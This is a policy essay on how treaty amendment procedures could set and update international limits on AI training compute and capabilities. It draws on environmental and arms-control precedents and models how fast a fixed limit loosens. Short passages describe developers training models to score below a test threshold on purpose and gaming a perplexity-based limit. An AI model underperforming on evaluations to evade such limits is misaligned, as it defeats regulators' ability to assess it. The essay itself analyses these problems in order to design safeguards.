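Scholars of environmental law tend to be comfortable with these procedures. Jutta Brunnée wrote in 2002 that conventional law-making is too slow to keep up with environmental decline. In *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, Scott argues that the newer treaty procedures stretch the traditional rules but do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. She also asks whether they should go further.

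*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) is the main statement of the opposite view. Helfer calls an obligation nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted it. This definition covers tacit acceptance, even with an opt-out, as well as changes that bind objectors. One of his examples is the International Monetary Fund, where three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes can approve certain amendments that bind every member. He also quotes the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because nobody can accept the substance of a text that doesn't exist yet.

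Helfer's more practical objection is that a state can break a rule it dislikes, even if it approved the procedure that produced it. The state could also try to renegotiate or leave, but he thinks leaving is often very difficult and non-compliance is the most likely response. Treaties that require each state's consent tend to have too few members, while rules imposed without consent may bind every state but be widely ignored.

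Whether that happens depends on the problem. Helfer thinks imposed rules can work when each state wants to comply as long as the others do. His example is counter-terrorism, where one country with weak controls can endanger the rest. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required all 191 member states to act against the financing of terrorism. It took the core rules from a treaty that only four countries had ratified. Compliance with environmental rules is harder to secure because each country gains by letting others bear the cost. It depends on outside pressure or on benefits reserved for participants, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and fund. Helfer is most doubtful that imposed rules can work for human rights.

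Helfer asks when such rules make states better off and mostly leaves aside their legitimacy. Krisch (2013), in *From Consent to Consultation*, is more concerned with who gets to decide. He finds only limited pressure on the traditional rules for making treaties. He sees a larger shift towards informal institutions and smaller groups of states, which can act faster but are more hierarchical, with consultation making up for some of the missing consent. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, a reply to a related article, describe his work as mainly descriptive but raise the same concern about hierarchy.

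Wassenaar fits Krisch's account well because its lists are informal and it holds talks with partner countries that have no vote. MIRI's draft AI agreement would go further by giving two governments that kind of control over a binding treaty.

The defence that states accepted the procedure when they joined seems convincing when a state could foresee roughly how far a change might go, as with the Montreal Protocol's timetables. It is much less convincing for a change like the shipping charge. An opt-out helps in such cases because it lets a state refuse the part it did not foresee.

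An opt-out protects a state's consent only if someone in its government is paying attention. Teichman and Zamir think using defaults to steer states is generally easier to justify than using them to steer individuals, because states have less of a claim to personal autonomy and, with no world legislature, the alternative is often to do nothing. But they see a problem when negotiators set a default to influence whether their own governments ratify, because diplomats are then taking over a decision that belongs to politicians. The same could happen with tacit acceptance if only the officials who negotiated a change know about the deadline to object.

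### Easy procedures for easy subjects

States usually choose a simplified procedure when they expect the changes to be minor. Kyoto's drafters excluded the emission targets from theirs, and New START's drafters excluded the warhead ceiling. The chemical weapons schedules are less of an exception than they look, because the convention's general ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

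This creates a selection problem in the record. A procedure may look successful because it works well, or because governments used it only for matters they hardly disagreed about. Suppose that 90% of proposals under such procedures are minor and 10% are contentious, and that states adopt 95% of the minor ones and 40% of the contentious ones. The overall success rate is 89.5%, but the relevant rate for someone planning a contentious limit is 40%.

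The same thing happens within each treaty, because governments tend not to propose amendments they expect to be rejected. No one has proposed an amendment to the IAEA's lists, so its Board has never rejected one.

The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample, since its adjustments have forced whole industries to change what they make. But its fund and trade restrictions helped keep states' support, and it didn't require any state to give up a military advantage. Some governments would see a limit on AI training as requiring that, so even this record may not transfer well to AI thresholds.

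Comparisons within a single treaty are more reliable than comparisons between treaties. The change in the ship safety rules is good evidence that tacit acceptance brings into force amendments that states would otherwise neglect, but it provides little evidence about amendments that states actively oppose. The best evidence on those comes from MARPOL. Its committee adopted fuel-reporting rules in 2016 that took effect on schedule, but has now twice put off adopting a charge on emissions under the same voting rule and objection period.

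## Which procedure would suit AI compute and capability thresholds

An international limit on training compute would need an amendment procedure that can lower it within months, that no single state can stall, and that binds every country with large data centres. No existing procedure meets all three requirements. A treaty could come closer by setting most of the reductions before any state joins, so that later decisions only have to correct them. Capability thresholds would need different rules because they depend on tests and judgement.

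### How fast a fixed limit loosens

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a compute limit left unchanged for t years allows the equivalent of g^t times as much compute as it did at the start.

Ho and colleagues based their estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* on a single capability scale that combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. On average, a model gained 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute. The most capable models also gained 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute explained. This makes g equal to e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3.

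| Time without a change | A procedure that takes this long | Loosening if g = 3 | Loosening if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | An emergency change in MIRI's draft, before it lapses | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | A CITES listing, after adoption | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Six months | A Montreal Protocol adjustment, after notification | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 months | A MARPOL amendment, after adoption | 4.3 times | 11 times |
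| 600 days | The first Novichok entries, after the proposal | 6.1 times | 19 times |

The delay runs from when the limit was last at the right level, which may be long before anyone proposes a new one. If governments took a year to propose and adopt a change and then waited 16 months for it to take effect, the limit would have loosened by a factor of about 65 at g = 6.

These figures are only a rough guide, because g is uncertain. Ho and colleagues got values from 1 to 50, depending largely on which Llama models they used. If g is 1, the limit never loosens, and if it is 50, the limit loosens by a factor of about 180 in 16 months. Their central estimate was 9 when they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate for developers catching up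 with a level others have already reached, though the discussion of it includes several reasons to think the figure is too high.

The formula also assumes that methods improve steadily and at the same rate for models of every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more when more compute was used, so a low limit might loosen more slowly than evidence from the largest models suggests. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

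And the pace may be increasing. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If efficiency gains alone came twice as fast, g would rise from 6 to 36, and a limit would loosen by a factor of about 120 in 16 months. But the finding covers Anthropic's overall progress, so it doesn't show that g has changed that much.

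Finally, the formula covers only training. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so some of their advantage over other models comes from computation during use, which a training limit does not restrict. Since September 2024, the best scores on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

### The existing procedures between rivals

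Suppose the United States, China and the other countries with large AI developers want to agree on a cap. At g = 6, a six-month delay in amending the cap loosens it by a factor of 2.4, which the drafters could offset by setting it somewhat lower at the start. To offset a 16-month delay, they would have to set it eleven times lower, which would ban many training runs that are not yet dangerous. A suitable procedure should therefore take about six months, including the time to propose and adopt a change.

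Ratification and tacit acceptance, as the shipping conventions use it, are both too slow for AI thresholds. The chemical weapons procedure takes about 360 days even when nobody objects, long enough for the cap to loosen almost six times. New START's commission and the IAEA's Board had fast enough procedures, but either government could block the commission by not attending, and the Board has never used its power. The European Commission can probably change its threshold in under a year, but it acts for a union with its own parliament and courts, and the United States and China share no such institutions.

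CITES amendments take effect fairly quickly, but states can opt out of them. An opt-out does limited damage to a wildlife treaty because the total harm is the sum of each country's trade. If ten countries export the same number of sharks and nine of them stop, the catch for export falls by 90%. With advanced AI, the danger depends much more on the single most capable system. If nine of ten major developers stay below a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the tenth trains a model at 10^26, the nine have only fallen behind a model that used 100 times the permitted compute.

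If one rival opted out, the other would have a strong reason to do the same and would probably not accept staying bound for long. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year exemption could be enough for China to overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

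A treaty could close this gap by binding states that lose a vote, as the Montreal Protocol does. But a powerful state might refuse to let others decide how far it can develop a technology with military uses, or it might disobey their decision. In Finke's scenario, the parties have no technical means of shutting down one another's AI projects, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A majority could therefore lower the cap without changing what the outvoted state does.

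If each rival has a veto, either can keep an outdated limit in place, but without a veto they may not join. States can avoid part of this problem by consenting in advance to a series of reductions during the negotiations, while each is still free to walk away. No vote is then needed when a reduction falls due.

Ratifying a timetable would also help with domestic law. A legislature that ratifies one has seen every number and can copy the whole timetable into its own statute on the same day. Future decisions by an international body are harder to accept in advance, as the American ruling on methyl bromide showed. To enforce such decisions, each country would have to give a national regulator the power to stop a training run at short notice.

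### A combined design

The design below is an inference from the earlier cases, and no treaty or draft combines these rules. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what is safe.

1. The limit halves every six months until it reaches 10^23 FLOP.
2. Between these steps, a panel of experts can propose cutting the limit in force by up to half. The cut takes effect after 30 days unless a party objects in writing. An objection stops the cut but not the timetable.
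3. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately lower the limit to as little as a fifth of its current level. The cut lapses after 30 days unless the parties agree to keep it, and the same evidence cannot justify a second one.
4. Raising the limit or pausing the timetable requires consensus.

Most of these ideas come from earlier treaties and proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is one of several earlier proposals for a treaty built around a compute threshold. The automatic reductions resemble the Montreal Protocol's phase-out timetables, and the objection period is a shorter version of the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The emergency power comes from MIRI's draft, except that here no government can cancel a cut during its thirty days. Finke proposed that the parties must agree before relaxing a cap.

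Halving the limit every six months lowers it by a factor of four a year, which lies between the two estimates of g. The timetable could instead follow a measure of progress, but the available measures are not reliable enough to adjust the limit automatically. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A panel can investigate such a result before changing the limit, while an automatic rule would often cut the limit unnecessarily.

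The rules make tightening the limit easier than loosening it because a limit that is too high could lead to irreversible harm. Someone may train a system that nobody can control, or publish one that others can misuse. If the limit is too low for a year, developers and their customers lose a year of progress, some of it in medicine, but development can resume later. The argument is weaker for people who think such dangerous systems are unlikely, and they would want a slower timetable or none.

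Developers would also need to know what happens to training runs already under way when a threshold is lowered. A reasonable rule would give them 30 days to finish a lawful run after a scheduled or expert cut, but pause the run after an emergency cut. Companies would know the scheduled dates years ahead, so few should be caught unprepared.

### Two years from a limit of 10^25 FLOP

The table follows the design over two years. The last two columns show how much computation it would take, using the methods available at the start, to get the same result as training at the limit.

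| Month | What happens | Limit in force (FLOP) | Equivalent if g = 3 | Equivalent if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The treaty takes effect | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 6 | Scheduled halving | 5 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 9 | An expert cut takes effect | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 12 | Scheduled halving | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 15 | A party objects to another expert cut | 1.25 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
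| 16 | Emergency cut | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 17 | The emergency cut lapses | 1.25 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 18 | Scheduled halving | 6.25 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 24 | Scheduled halving | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

In month 8 the panel reports that methods are improving faster than the timetable assumes. It proposes halving the limit, nobody objects, and the cut takes effect in month 9. In month 14 it proposes halving the limit again, to 6.25 × 10^23 FLOP. One government objects that the evidence is weak and that its largest developer has already planned a run above that level, so the limit stays at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

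In month 16, testers find that a model trained just below the limit can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. The head of the technical body orders an emergency cut to the limit. The parties use the thirty days to examine the model and agree on security measures for similar ones, but they do not agree to keep the lower limit, so it lapses.

The timetable then halves the limit in month 18, to the level the government had objected to. The objection has delayed that level by three months, and every later step starts from a limit twice as high as it would otherwise have been. The panel can propose the cut again with better evidence.

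If g is 6, the cap is almost as strict at the end of the two years as at the start. It is loosest just before the first step, when it allows the equivalent of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 3.6 × 10^26 by the end of the two years. If g is 3, the cap becomes much stricter than the parties intended, and they would have good reason to pause the timetable.

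In a treaty with ninety parties, a developer might persuade a small government to object. Drafters could require several objections to block an amendment, or reserve the right to object for countries with a large share of the world's AI chips, as the shipping conventions give weight to tonnage. The second rule would suit the United States and China, but smaller countries would have to accept cuts to the thresholds made by experts, which only the large countries could block.

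### When the parties cannot agree

The most important design choice may be what happens if the parties agree on nothing, for example if they stop cooperating on the first day and adopt no decisions for two years.

| Default | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Equivalent if g = 3 | Equivalent if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| The schedule continues | 6.25 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
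| The limit lapses | None | No limit | No limit |

The default also determines which side has to bargain. If the old number stays, a government that wants a looser cap can wait while better methods loosen it. If the limit lapses instead, a government that wants no cap can also wait. Finke adds that an expiry date gives companies and other interested groups a single moment to influence the decision to renew. Under a continuing schedule, the governments that want a looser cap have to persuade the others and might offer inspections or safety measures in return.

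The same advantage makes the schedule harder for countries to accept. A country whose companies are behind may see it as a promise never to catch up, and one whose companies are ahead may not want to give up its lead. Countries might then agree to the schedule only if it has an expiry date, though it could still keep running until that date.

No schedule can continue forever. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and halves every six months reaches 10^23 after three and a half years. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computation in roughly ten weeks. Inspectors cannot easily watch every cluster of that size, and if methods keep improving, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to cause concern.

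Before then, the parties would also have to slow the improvement in methods. MIRI's draft would ban some AI research for this reason. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes the milder proposal that companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips and move most of the chips away from capabilities research. By its rough estimate, a 15% cap on that research from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. Forethought sees moderate evidence that limits on research would fail without limits on compute, so a treaty would probably need both.

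### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold would not loosen as training methods improve, because it measures what the model can do. But a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, so this threshold works best as a second check. The compute limit would determine which training runs may start, and tests during and after training would determine whether a developer may continue or release the model.

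Tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which means the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If a treaty set its threshold at 80% on a particular test, models that were not dangerous might soon exceed the threshold, or developers might train models to score below it on purpose.

The results also need interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, whether that improvement is dangerous depends on how realistic the simulation was, how skilled the novices were and how much risk governments will accept.

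The leading developers have recently discussed a measure that would need less interpretation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that they compare models by how well they predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. He suggested "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls the measure an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

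One drawback of a limit based only on prediction scores is that it misses improvements made later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same prediction scores, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

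Developers could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so it would get the worst possible score. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, partly because developers could amend the standard as they found its weaknesses.

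A list with written criteria may suit a treaty better than any single number. The chemical weapons schedules and CITES both use such lists. One annex could describe each dangerous ability in words, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and set the criteria for judging whether a model has it. A separate list would name the tests that currently count as evidence. Experts could replace a test under the 30-day objection rule, because a better test would not change what the states had agreed to prevent.

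Adding a new ability to the treaty's list would change what the parties had agreed, so rival states would probably insist on consensus. This would leave a gap when testers discovered an unlisted ability. The emergency power could cover that ability for thirty days, after which the treaty would have to rely on the compute limit.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar problem in deciding which uses of chips count as work on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that holds up when companies try to get around it and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They would also rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. A treaty could apply that preference to outdated tests by treating a model that scored close to full marks as having the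 tested ability until experts approved a harder test or its developer showed otherwise.

### Objections to the design

Frequent reductions could drive states out of the treaty, and Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than the time between two scheduled steps. Even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example is an outside country about to overtake the members.

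The timetable should cause fewer surprises than a series of votes, because each state knows before joining that the limit will fall to a sixteenth of its starting level in two years. Expert and emergency cuts are harder to foresee, but the rules limit their size. If the United States or China rejects any automatic reduction, the design fails. The two governments would then need something like New START's commission, where both must agree to every change.

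Another objection, which is partly right, is that the experts would be making political choices. Ho and colleagues' estimates of g run from 1 to 50, so a panel that chose a number from that range would also be choosing how cautious to be. A government may also weigh the risks differently from its experts. Finke gives the example of a state that worries more about unemployment than its experts do. It would help to ask the panel a narrower question, such as how much compute a developer now needs to match a model trained at the original limit. Governments would already have made their main decision about risk in the treaty's timetable, and any government that distrusted the panel's answer could object.

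Much of the evidence that an international panel would need to see would be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. Governments would have to accept conclusions that they could not fully check, so rivals might each want their own experts on the panel.

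Another serious objection is that the design is a ratchet that would keep needless limits in place. At g = 3, the two-year example ends with a cap equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, less than a third of what the parties agreed to. A country that was behind might refuse to raise the cap just to hold back the leader. Under CITES, the peregrine falcon stayed on the strictest list after its numbers recovered, even though changing its listing needed only a two-thirds majority.

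Tacit acceptance could make limits easier to loosen without giving up consensus. If the panel found that methods were improving more slowly than expected, it could recommend a pause or a higher limit, which would take effect after 30 days unless a party objected. A needless limit would then survive only if a government actively defended it. Exceptions for particular uses, such as the medical and self-driving systems that MIRI's draft mentions, would reduce the burden in the meantime.

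Any increase should also come in small steps, as Finke suggests. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers under a cap can accumulate better methods that they cannot yet use at full scale. If the parties in the example returned to 10^25 FLOP all at once after two years, and g were 6, developers could immediately train models equivalent to those trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP using the original methods.
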